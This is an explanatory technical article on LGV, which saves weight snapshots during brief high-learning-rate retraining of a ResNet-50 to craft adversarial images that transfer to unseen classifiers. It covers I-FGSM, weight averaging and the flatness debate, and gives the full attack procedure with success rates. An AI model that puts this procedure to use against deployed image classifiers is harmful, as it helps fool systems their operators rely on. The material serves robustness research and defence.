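# Collecting surrogate weights along a high-learning-rate training trajectory for transfer attacks

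## Transfer attacks, surrogate models and the loss landscape

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Finding such an alteration normally takes full access to the classifier, because the standard methods follow the gradient of its error with respect to the pixels. However, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, recount the early finding that an image designed to fool one network often fools another. An attacker can therefore carry out a transfer attack by crafting the image on their own model, the surrogate model, and presenting it to a hidden one, the target model.

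In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied transfer between large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Their adversarial images also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know. They found that the boundaries at which different networks switch from one label to another lay close together, which explains why transfer is possible. But the networks' gradients were nearly at right angles to each other, which explains why it is unreliable. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient is not following the target's, and has to hope that it still leads to a region the target also misclassifies.

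The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the surrogate. Most researchers used an ordinary trained network as the surrogate and worked on improving the attack. In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) changed the surrogate instead. Their method, Large Geometric Vicinity (LGV), trains a finished classifier for a few more epochs (passes through the training data) at a high constant learning rate, and attacks the sets of weights saved along the way.

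### The threat model and the perturbation limit

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Here the attacker has training data and a surrogate whose weights and gradients they can inspect, but cannot see the target's weights, its gradients or its outputs on trial images. *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (Gubri, 2023) calls this the "NoBox" setting. Attacks that do query the target need hundreds of queries at best and usually several thousand, which is impractical when the operator restricts access or when each trial requires printing a picture and holding it up to a camera.

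An attack that does not query its target needs a surrogate model. Gubri calculates that training one network on ImageNet for 130 epochs takes about 167 million forward and backward passes, while attacking a single image takes between 5 and 50. A method that reuses a trained network is therefore appealing.

Experiments do not always follow the threat model exactly. Gubri and colleagues used the same settings for all their targets, since an attacker would not know the target's architecture, but they chose those settings by measuring success on the same eight targets with a separate set of images. A real attacker would need stand-in targets to choose the settings.

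Formally, let $x$ be an image with true label $y$, $f_s$ the surrogate and $f_t$ the target. The attacker uses $f_s$ alone to choose a perturbation $\delta$, and succeeds if

$$f_t(x+\delta)\neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. The number $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $p$ sets the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single value. A digital colour image stores red, green and blue levels for each pixel, each from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive these levels divided by 255. A limit of $\epsilon = 4/255$ therefore lets each level change by at most 4, so a red level of 120 can end anywhere from 116 to 124.

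The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Gubri and colleagues limit it to 3. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about two levels out of 255. The limit also permits very uneven changes, such as changing nine values from 0 to 255 and leaving the rest fixed.

Most papers allow perturbations of up to 16/255, and researchers disagree about whether that is small. Kurakin and colleagues judged that people see such a perturbation as slight noise, if they see it at all. Gubri reproduces a small picture of a frog that has begun to look like a deer at 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also object to large perturbations, but for a different reason. They argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a large perturbation can damage an image's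 content so much that many models fail on it, even if the attack has found no weakness that those models share. They recommend 4/255 as the main test for untargeted attacks. The LGV experiments use this limit, so their success rates are not comparable with those measured at 16/255.

The transfer success rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassifies:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_t(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\big],$$

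where the bracketed term counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Experimenters usually start only from images that all the targets classify correctly. Otherwise the attack would get credit for mistakes that the target makes anyway.

### I-FGSM and overfitting to the surrogate

The usual way to craft the perturbation is I-FGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced under the name "basic iterative method". It needs a loss $\mathcal{L}(x;y,w)$, a number that grows as the network with weights $w$ gives less probability to the true label $y$. The standard choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. Starting from $x_0 = x$, the attack repeats

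$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t;y,w)\big).$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then limits each value's change from the original to $\epsilon$, and a final clip keeps the image valid. For the L2 norm, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shortens the perturbation whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. Gubri and colleagues run 50 iterations with $\alpha=\epsilon/10$. With $\epsilon=4/255$, each step changes a value by 0.4 of a level, and ten steps in the same direction reach the limit, so 50 iterations leave the attack ample room to change direction.

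I-FGSM can fool its surrogate more often than FGSM, the one-step version, but transfer less well. In a benchmark at $\epsilon = 16/255$ in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) crafted images on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and tested them on VGG-16, an older architecture. Ten iterations of I-FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. FGSM, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%.

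Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe this as overfitting, by analogy with a model that memorizes its training data. Each step greedily follows the local gradient, so the image can end on a poor local maximum, a peak in the surrogate's loss that depends on that network's particular weights. The target has different weights and may have no peak there. They instead accumulate past gradients in a running sum and step along that sum, which smooths the path. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, this change alone raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% with the same surrogate and number of steps, which fits the overfitting explanation well.

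With an ordinary ResNet-50 as surrogate and a perturbation limit of 4/255, Gubri and colleagues found that transfer success kept rising until about 50 iterations for all eight targets. How soon extra iterations overfit the surrogate seems to depend on the perturbation limit, the step size, and the surrogate and target models.

### Attacking several models at once

Another remedy is to craft the image on an ensemble, a set of several models. If one perturbation fools them all, it is less likely to rest on the quirks of any one of them. With weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$, the direct approach averages the gradients at every step:

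$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t;y,w_k).$$

This is the same as taking the gradient of the average loss. The attacker can instead average the predicted probabilities or the logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Dong and colleagues found that averaging logits worked best. Each variant needs a forward and a backward pass through each of the $K$ models at every step, so 50 steps on ten models take 500 passes of each kind, compared with 50 on a single model.

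An attack needs less computation if each step follows the gradient of only one model, with the model changing from step to step. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) call this a longitudinal ensemble in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*. They tested it on "ghost networks", variants of one trained network made by randomly disturbing its internal connections. The table gives average success against unseen models for I-FGSM with a ResNet-50 as the base network, at a limit of 8/255.

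| Surrogate | Models per step | Success rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base network | 1 | 16.3% | 1 |
| One ghost network | 1 | 8.4% | 1 |
| Ten ghost networks, one per step | 1 | 23.4% | 1 |
| Ten ghost networks, all at each step | 10 | 28.8% | 10 |

Taking turns among the ghosts captured more than half of the gain with a tenth of the computation. With Inception-v3 as the base network, the two ways of using ten ghosts tied at 6.3%. A single ghost (second row) is a worse surrogate than the network it came from, and the benefit appears only when the attack moves among several ghosts.

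Using one model per step makes the path noisier, since successive gradients come from different networks. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that disagreement among the models' gradients can lead an ensemble attack to poor local optima, and reports better transfer after reducing it. Gubri and colleagues still use one model per iteration, shuffling the saved models and starting again from the first when they run out. This takes the same computation as attacking a single network, so any advantage of their ensemble cannot come from extra gradients. The attacker does, however, have to store every set of weights.

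### Learning rates and the shape of the loss

Training uses the same loss as the attack but moves something else. The attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss; training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower it. The usual algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It draws a small random batch $B$ of training images, computes the average loss $\mathcal{L}_B$ on them, and updates

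$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_B(w).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step. Because each batch is only a sample, its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over the full data, and a large $\eta$ magnifies the noise. Large steps help the weights move quickly early in training but later keep them from settling, so practitioners lower the rate as training proceeds. Gubri and colleagues start from ResNet-50 networks trained for 130 epochs on a common schedule, in which the rate starts at 0.1 and is cut tenfold every 30 epochs. By the last ten epochs the rate had fallen to 0.00001 and the weights were barely moving. Raising the rate makes them move again. LGV saves weights during this movement, as does an older technique that averages the saved weights to improve accuracy.

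The average loss over the training data is a function $\mathcal{L}(w)$ of the weights alone. People call this function the loss landscape, by analogy with height over a map, although the map for a ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 dimensions, one for each weight. The weights of a trained network lie near the bottom of a valley, which is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from the bottom and flat if it rises slowly.

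The Hessian $H$, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of weights, puts numbers on this. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and for a small displacement $d$

$$\mathcal{L}(w+d)\approx\mathcal{L}(w)+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H\,d .$$

The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature along the steepest direction, where a move of length $r$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}r^2$. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature, which determines the expected rise for a move of a given length in a random direction.

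These two measures can give very different impressions of how quickly the loss rises around the same minimum. Suppose that $\lambda_{\max}$ is 500 and the trace is 15,000. A move of length 0.1 along the steepest direction then adds about 2.5 to the loss, which would ruin a classifier whose loss is near 1. The same move in a random direction adds about three millionths, because the loss is almost flat in nearly all of the 25 million directions. Both measures describe the loss only near the minimum and can miss a steep rise further out, so experimenters often record the loss at increasing distances from the minimum.

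Averaging weights or adding noise to them changes a network's internal signals. Batch normalization rescales these signals with means and variances estimated during training, so changing the weights by hand leaves those stored statistics out of date. The experimenter must recompute them, as Gubri and colleagues do with a forward pass over 10% of the training data, or the network may fail for reasons unrelated to where its weights lie in the loss landscape.

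## Averaging weights along training to improve accuracy

Averaging the weights from a training run is a much older idea than LGV. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) traces it to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990. Noisy gradient steps scatter the weights around a minimum, and averaging cancels much of the scatter. LGV borrows the version in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018), called stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which keeps the learning rate high while collecting the weights.

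### The procedure and its accuracy

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) starts from a network that has completed all or about three quarters of ordinary training, then continues SGD with either a constant or a cyclical learning rate. With a constant rate, the weights are copied after every epoch. A cyclical rate falls steadily from a high value to a low one and then jumps straight back, and the weights are copied at each low point. The cyclical schedule gives more accurate copies because small steps follow each large move, but the constant schedule moves the weights further.

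Each new copy $w$ enters a running average $\bar w$:

$$\bar w \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar w + w}{n+1},$$

where $n$ counts the networks already in the average, including the starting one. This takes memory for one extra set of weights and almost no computation. The average has no influence on training, since SGD continues from $w$ and not from $\bar w$. At the end, one forward pass over the training data recomputes the batch-normalization statistics.

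The table gives test accuracy in percent. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small pictures in 100 categories.

| Data | Network | Ordinary training | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, extra epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15 | – | 76.97 |
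| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.31 | – | 78.94 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 77.65 | – | 78.44 |

SWA trains for 50% more epochs on CIFAR-100 and ten more on ImageNet. The ImageNet rows compare SWA with the network it started from, so they do not separate the effect of averaging from that of longer training. The CIFAR-100 rows do separate them, and SWA is still more accurate.

In a more extreme test, Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet from random weights for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate of 0.05. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy, but averaging the weights from epoch 140 onwards produced a network with 81.7% accuracy, better than one trained in the ordinary way with a decaying rate.

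### The edge and the centre of the low-loss region

Izmailov and colleagues explain these gains geometrically, arguing that SGD visits points near the edge of a low-loss region and that the average of these points lies inside it. They first plotted the loss over the plane through the first, middle and last points of a training run, and all three lay near the edge of the region. The plot cannot show the loss at the run's other points because they do not lie in that plane.

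They also moved the weights of the SWA network and an ordinary network in ten random directions. Training loss and test error rose more slowly for the SWA network. The ordinary network had a slightly lower training loss, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage points higher.

The most direct evidence comes from the training loss and test error along the line between the two networks. The ordinary network lies next to a steep rise in training loss, while the SWA network lies on a wide, flat stretch of the same valley. The test error curve has a similar shape but is shifted sideways, so the two curves reach their minimums at different points. A point well inside the flat stretch can still have low test error despite this shift.

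The averaged network also makes similar predictions to an ensemble of the networks that went into it. Let $f(w)$ be the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to some label, and let $\Delta_i = w_i-\bar w$ be the deviation of network $i$ from the average. For small deviations,

$$f(w_i)\approx f(\bar w)+\nabla f(\bar w)^{\top}\Delta_i .$$

The deviations sum to zero, so the second term disappears when the predictions are averaged. The remaining difference between the ensemble and the averaged network is on the order of the squared deviations. In a test on CIFAR-100 with a cyclical learning rate, consecutive networks agreed on at most 87.33% of labels, while the averaged network agreed with the ensemble on 95.26%.

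### Constant-rate training as sampling

A year before SWA, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) analysed SGD with a constant learning rate. The weights approach a minimum and then keep moving around it. Eventually they reach a stationary distribution, where the probability of finding them in any given place stops changing.

The derivation rests on four assumptions:

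- The gradient noise is Gaussian, with covariance $C/S$ for batches of $S$ examples.
- $C$ is the same throughout the region that the weights visit.
- The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
- The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl whose Hessian $H$ curves upwards in every direction.

The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

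$$\Sigma H+H\Sigma=\frac{\eta}{S}\,C .$$

In one dimension, with curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, the weights have variance $\eta c/(2Sh)$. Doubling the learning rate $\eta$ doubles this variance, and higher curvature reduces it.

This distribution resembles a Bayesian posterior, which gives the plausibility of each setting of the weights given the training data and a prior. With $N$ training examples and the same bowl, the posterior variance is $1/(Nh)$. Both variances are inversely proportional to the curvature, so the two distributions coincide when $\eta = 2S/(Nc)$. In many dimensions, a single learning rate can match the posterior exactly only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. Otherwise, the best rate uses the average noise variance in place of $c$. Momentum changes the size of the distribution but not its shape.

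Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, checked these assumptions on deep networks and found they do not all hold. At the end of training, the Hessian of a 164-layer network had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. The formula for the best learning rate gave values about ten times those used in practice. The assumption about gradient noise held up better, as the total noise was nearly constant while the learning rate was constant. The posterior also looked close to Gaussian within the few dimensions the run had explored.

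If the snapshots behave like draws from a Gaussian, they lie near the edge of the distribution and their average lies closer to the centre. Izmailov and colleagues point out that in high dimensions almost every draw lies on a thin shell. For a standard Gaussian with as many dimensions as a ResNet-50 has weights, the shell's radius is about 5,055, and a draw's distance from the centre typically differs from that by less than 1. The average of 100 independent draws lies only about 506 from the centre. Successive snapshots of one run are not independent, so their average should stay farther from the centre.

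### Sampling new networks from the snapshots

SWA keeps only the mean of the snapshots. Maddox and colleagues also used their spread, in a method called SWA-Gaussian (SWAG). A full covariance matrix for a ResNet-50 would have about 650 trillion entries, so they approximate it in two parts. One is the variance of each weight taken separately. The other is a matrix $D$ whose columns are the last $K$ snapshots' deviations from the running average. A new network is

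$$\tilde w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D z_2 ,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ holds the separate variances, $z_1$ has one random number per weight and $z_2$ has only $K$. The $z_1$ term moves every weight independently. The $z_2$ term moves all the weights together, along directions in which training moved them. Each term alone would account for the variance, hence the factors of $1/\sqrt2$. Maddox and colleagues set $K=20$, drew 30 networks, recomputed the batch-normalization statistics of each and averaged their predicted probabilities.

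Sampling weights with SWAG improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. With a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 78.92% with SWA to 79.08% with SWAG, while test cross-entropy fell from 0.868 to 0.821. On CIFAR-100, SWAG had a much lower cross-entropy than an ensemble of the raw snapshots with a Wide ResNet (0.608 against 0.766), but a higher one with VGG-16 (0.948 against 0.898).

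Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, dropped the independent noise and searched only the space that the snapshots span. They collected snapshots at a high constant rate and computed their deviations from the SWA weights. Principal component analysis (PCA) then gave the few perpendicular directions along which the snapshots varied most. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $P$, every candidate network has the form

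$$w=\bar w+Pz,$$

and the unknown $z$ has perhaps five or ten entries instead of millions. Standard sampling methods that fail in the full weight space work well on so few numbers.

Because there are only ten unknowns, tens of thousands of training images constrain them so tightly that all the samples would be nearly the same network. The influence of the data was therefore weakened by raising the likelihood to a small power, 1/5,000 in the image experiments.

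They compared three subspaces for a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 to see whether the choice of directions matters. Ten random directions gave 80.17% accuracy and ten PCA directions gave 80.54%. A plane containing a low-loss curve between two separately trained networks gave 81.55%, but took about three times as much computation as training one network. PCA had only a small advantage over random directions, and Maddox and colleagues had measured 80.19% for the SWA network alone, so most of the accuracy seems to come from the centre of the subspace. The difference between random and PCA directions was clearer in cross-entropy, at 0.686 and 0.665 respectively.

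### The dispute over flatness

Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) object in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* that researchers rarely isolate and test the usual justifications for averaging. Some papers still present the flat-minimum account as settled background, including *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026).

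Results from Ajroldi and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that averaging helps mainly by removing noise, which lowering the learning rate also does. Across seven tasks, including image classification, translation and speech recognition, averaged networks reached a target score in 78% of the usual number of steps, but their best scores were only slightly better. Throughout training, the averaged network performed like one whose learning rate had already been lowered, and averaging added little once the rate had fallen to zero.

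Ajroldi and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the fixed-rate experiment of 2018. When they replaced the falling learning rate with averaging, performance was worse on every task but one, and they saw no inherent benefit from averaging at higher learning rates. However, they used a different optimizer and different tasks, so both findings may be right.

The link between large learning rates and flatness is better supported. On a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the weights move away whenever $\lambda > 2/\eta$. Gradient descent therefore can't settle in a minimum with curvature above 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, or above 20 at a rate of 0.1. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews theory that extends this stability argument to SGD.

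It is much less clear whether flat minima generalize better, meaning that they do better on new data. One problem is that rescaling weights can change flatness without changing the network's predictions. For example, if a unit computes $a\max(0,bx)$, multiplying $b$ by 10 and dividing $a$ by 10 leaves its output the same for every $x$ but makes the curvature with respect to $a$ 100 times larger. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that such changes can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp by many measures. *Flatness and Generalization* shows that rescaling can also flatten a minimum where the network fits its training data perfectly but generalizes badly.

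Experiments have not settled whether flat minima generalize better, and researchers disagree about what some of them found. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) cites a large 2020 comparison by Jiang and colleagues as evidence that sharpness predicts generalization better than other measures. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) lists the same comparison among studies that found little correlation between sharpness and generalization. The second paper also suggests that, at least in a simple matrix problem, flat minima may sometimes generalize well only because they lie close to solutions with small weights.

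Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common ways of improving generalization often led to sharper minima, including weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst loss near the current weights. The sharper networks could also be more accurate and more robust. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minima can generalize poorly even in convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys. Finding that SWA reaches a flatter minimum is therefore not enough to show that flatness made it more accurate.

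### Choosing a learning rate for accuracy or for attack

Gubri and colleagues name SWA, SWAG and subspace inference as the inspiration for LGV. The closest precedent is the SWAG experiment on ImageNet, in which Maddox and colleagues ran SGD for ten epochs from a trained network and saved four sets of weights per epoch. LGV does the same, but at a constant learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.001.

A learning rate of 0.05 is not extreme in itself. Izmailov and colleagues used it for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, and the averaged model still beat ordinary training. On ImageNet they used lower rates, cycling from 0.001 down to 0.00001, and their ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97%. Gubri and colleagues started from ResNet-50 networks with almost the same accuracy, 76.14%. After training at 0.05, accuracy fell to 72.17% for the averaged model and 70.83% for the ensemble of snapshots. Someone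 who wanted a better classifier would reject that learning rate, but an attacker only needs gradients that lead to images the target misclassifies.

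## The 2022 ImageNet experiment: forty snapshots from ten extra epochs

LGV briefly continues training a network to collect snapshots of its weights, then uses those snapshots to craft each adversarial image. Gubri and colleagues designed it after finding that even adding random noise to a trained network's weights makes the network a somewhat better surrogate. LGV replaces the noise with the weight changes that further training produces.

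### Collecting the snapshots

The initial model is a ResNet-50 after 130 epochs of ordinary training. The attacker continues to train it on the same data, changing only the learning rate and the number of epochs.

| Setting | Ordinary training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 130 | 10 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, cut tenfold every 30 epochs | 0.05 throughout |
| Momentum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Batch size | 256 | 256 |
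| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Weight decay adds a small multiple of each weight to its gradient, which pulls the weights towards zero. Momentum replaces the gradient with a running sum $v$, so that each training step is

$$v \leftarrow 0.9\,v+\nabla_w\mathcal{L}_B(w)+0.0001\,w,\qquad w\leftarrow w-0.05\,v .$$

If successive gradients were identical, $v$ would grow to ten times a single gradient, so the weights can move much faster than they would with a rate of 0.05 alone.

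The attacker collects the snapshots as follows:

1. Start from the initial model's weights, $w_0$.
2. Train for a quarter of an epoch.
3. Save a copy of the weights and return to step 2 without resetting anything, until there are 40 copies.

The 40 snapshots form the trajectory ensemble, which does not include the initial model. A quarter of an epoch covers about 320,000 images, or 1,250 training steps, so the whole run takes about 50,000 steps. The attacker keeps every snapshot, including the first, without checking its accuracy. Training updates the batch-normalization statistics, so the snapshots are ready to use. At 32 bits per weight, each snapshot takes about 102 megabytes and all 40 take about 4 gigabytes.

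The LGV implementation in torchattacks, a public library of attacks, starts a new pass through the training data for each quarter-epoch and stops after a quarter of the batches. With shuffled data, the ten epochs still have the right number of steps, but some images come up more often than others. Without shuffling, the network would train on the same quarter of the data forty times.

### One image through the attack

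The attack is I-FGSM with a different snapshot at each step. The attacker shuffles the snapshots into an order $w_{(0)},\dots,w_{(39)}$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x_t;y,w_{(t\bmod 40)})\big)$$

for 50 steps, with $\alpha=\epsilon/10$ as before.

Suppose the image is a photograph of a tabby cat, the limit is 4/255, one of the red levels is 120, and the shuffle puts snapshot 27 first. The attacker feeds the photograph to that network and computes the gradient of its loss for the label "tabby cat" with respect to every colour value. If the gradient for that red level is positive, the attacker raises the level to 120.4. The attacker then feeds the altered picture to the next network, say snapshot 9. If its gradient for the same red level is negative, the level goes back to 120. After 40 steps the attacker has used every snapshot once,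 and the last ten steps reuse the first ten snapshots.

The change in each colour value depends on how many gradients point up and how many point down. If a value starts at 120 and 28 of the 50 gradients point up while 22 point down, it ends at 122.4, provided it never reaches the limit. If all 50 point up, it reaches the limit of 124 after ten steps and stays there. When the snapshots' gradients conflict, the value ends close to where it began, so the largest changes tend to occur where many snapshots' gradients point the same way.

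The attacker now submits the finished picture to the target, perhaps a DenseNet-201 that was not used to make the picture. The attack succeeds if the target predicts any label other than "tabby cat".

The pseudocode in the 2022 paper adds the raw gradient multiplied by $\alpha$. If implemented as written, the length of each step would depend on how steep the loss is. The version in Gubri's thesis rescales the gradient to size $\alpha$ before adding it. The 2022 pseudocode also reshuffles the snapshots for each image, whereas torchattacks shuffles them once and keeps cycling through the same order. With 40 snapshots and 50 steps per batch of images, the second batch in torchattacks starts from the eleventh snapshot.

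### The cost in training and gradients

The ten extra epochs require about 12.8 million forward and backward passes, which adds 7.7% (10/130) to the roughly 167 million used to train the initial model.

Crafting an image takes 50 backward passes, the same as with a single network, whereas using all 40 snapshots at every step would take 2,000. The torchattacks version lets the attacker choose how many snapshots to use per step, and its documentation reports that using more generally improves the results. For a single-step attack such as FGSM, the documentation recommends using all the snapshots at once, since the attack would otherwise use only one.

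The 7.7% figure makes LGV seem to need less computation than it does for an attacker who can download a trained network, as Gubri and colleagues did. For that attacker, the ten extra epochs are almost all of the computation. They take as many passes as a 50-step attack on about 256,000 images, while competing techniques need no training. But the attacker can reuse the snapshots for any number of images and targets. Gubri and colleagues have also published their snapshots, so someone attacking with a ResNet-50 can skip the training.

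### The targets and the competing techniques

Gubri and colleagues drew 2,000 ImageNet images at random from those that all eight targets classify correctly. One target is a ResNet-50, which has the surrogate's architecture but different weights. Three more are variants of that architecture. ResNet-152 has more layers, WideResNet-50 has wider ones, and ResNeXt-50 splits its layers into parallel groups. The other four, DenseNet-201, VGG19, Inception v1 and Inception v3, belong to other architecture families.

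Gubri, Cordy and colleagues ran the experiment three times, each time with a new starting network, new images and a new random seed. Their published code, *lgv geometric transferability*, lists nine starting networks. They used three for the reported results, three to choose the settings, and three for a separate test of the directions in which the snapshots differ. They therefore did not tune the settings on the networks used for the results.

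The comparison covers four techniques that improve an attack without training the surrogate further. All of them use 50 gradients per image.

- Momentum steps along a running sum of past gradients, keeping 90% of the old sum each time.
- Input diversity randomly resizes the picture, to no less than 90% of its size, before about half of the gradient computations. This makes the perturbation less dependent on exact pixel positions.
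- Ghost networks randomly strengthen or weaken the surrogate's skip connections, by up to 22%. A skip connection carries a signal around a block of layers and adds it to the block's output.
- The skip-gradient method, from *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020), multiplies the gradient that flows back through each block by 0.2 and leaves the gradient through the skip connection alone. The skip connections then have more influence on the attack.

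Four techniques allow fifteen combinations, counting each alone. Gubri and colleagues tested the nine that earlier papers had tested, which pair ghost networks only with momentum. They claim that LGV beats all combinations, but they did not test ghost networks with input diversity or with skip-gradient.

### Success against the eight targets

The table gives transfer success rates in percent, averaged over the three runs. "Best rival" is the highest rate that any of the nine combinations reached against that target from the initial model.

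| Target | Initial, L-infinity | Best rival, L-infinity | LGV, L-infinity | Initial, L2 | Best rival, L2 | LGV, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 81.2 | 95.4 | 53.9 | 82.2 | 96.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 85.5 | 37.9 | 68.0 | 90.1 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8 | 68.7 | 83.7 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 88.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 | 70.0 | 82.1 | 40.5 | 72.5 | 87.2 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 50.9 | 69.3 | 22.7 | 53.8 | 79.6 |
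| VGG19 | 16.6 | 56.0 | 67.8 | 21.1 | 54.6 | 78.0 |
| Inception v1 | 10.4 | 42.1 | 58.1 | 13.6 | 40.5 | 71.8 |
| Inception v3 | 5.3 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 7.9 | 25.8 | 42.8 |

Under the L-infinity limit, LGV raised the success rate by 48 to 56 percentage points against every target except Inception v3. The gain was about as large for VGG19 as for the ResNet-50 target, so LGV found weaknesses that are not specific to the surrogate's architecture. It also beat the best competing method for each of these seven targets by 12 to 19 points, even though most of those methods combined three techniques and LGV used none of them.

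The exception is Inception v3, which LGV fooled on only a quarter of the images, beating the best rival by less than two points. LGV's rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across the three runs, so this is close to a tie. One of the untested combinations might have done better.

Gubri and colleagues found that LGV's success against both Inception targets was already falling by 50 steps, while attacks crafted on the initial model were still at their best. They kept 50 steps for every method, which slightly favoured the initial model.

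The near-tie disappeared under the L2 limit, where LGV led by 17 points on Inception v3 and by at least 14 on every other target. Success rates were also generally higher than under the L-infinity limit, even though an evenly spread L2 perturbation can change each colour value by only about two levels, compared with four under L-infinity. But the L2 attack can change values more where the gradient is largest, whereas I-FGSM with signs changes them all equally.

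### Which techniques add to LGV

LGV changes only the surrogate, so an attacker can combine it with any of the four techniques. The next table gives the average change in success rate across the eight targets, in percentage points, when each technique is added to the attack. These changes are calculated from the rates in Gubri and colleagues' paper and its appendix.

| Added technique | Initial, L-infinity | LGV, L-infinity | Initial, L2 | LGV, L2 |
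|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | +24.0 | +4.8 | +28.2 | +4.5 |
| Momentum | +5.2 | +3.1 | −3.2 | −5.2 |
| Ghost networks | +10.5 | −2.0 | +16.1 | −1.0 |
| Skip-gradient | +15.8 | −4.6 | +9.3 | −13.1 |

Input diversity was the only technique that helped LGV on average under both limits. Its gain shrank partly because LGV left less room for improvement, especially on the ResNet targets. Where there was room, input diversity helped a great deal. Under the L-infinity limit, it raised success on Inception v1 from 58.1% to 71.5% and on Inception v3 from 25.3% to 38.9%. On the ResNet-50 target, it lowered success slightly.

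Momentum made attacks on all eight targets more successful under the L-infinity limit and less successful under the L2 limit. It also weakened attacks from the initial model under the L2 limit, so the harm there has little to do with LGV.

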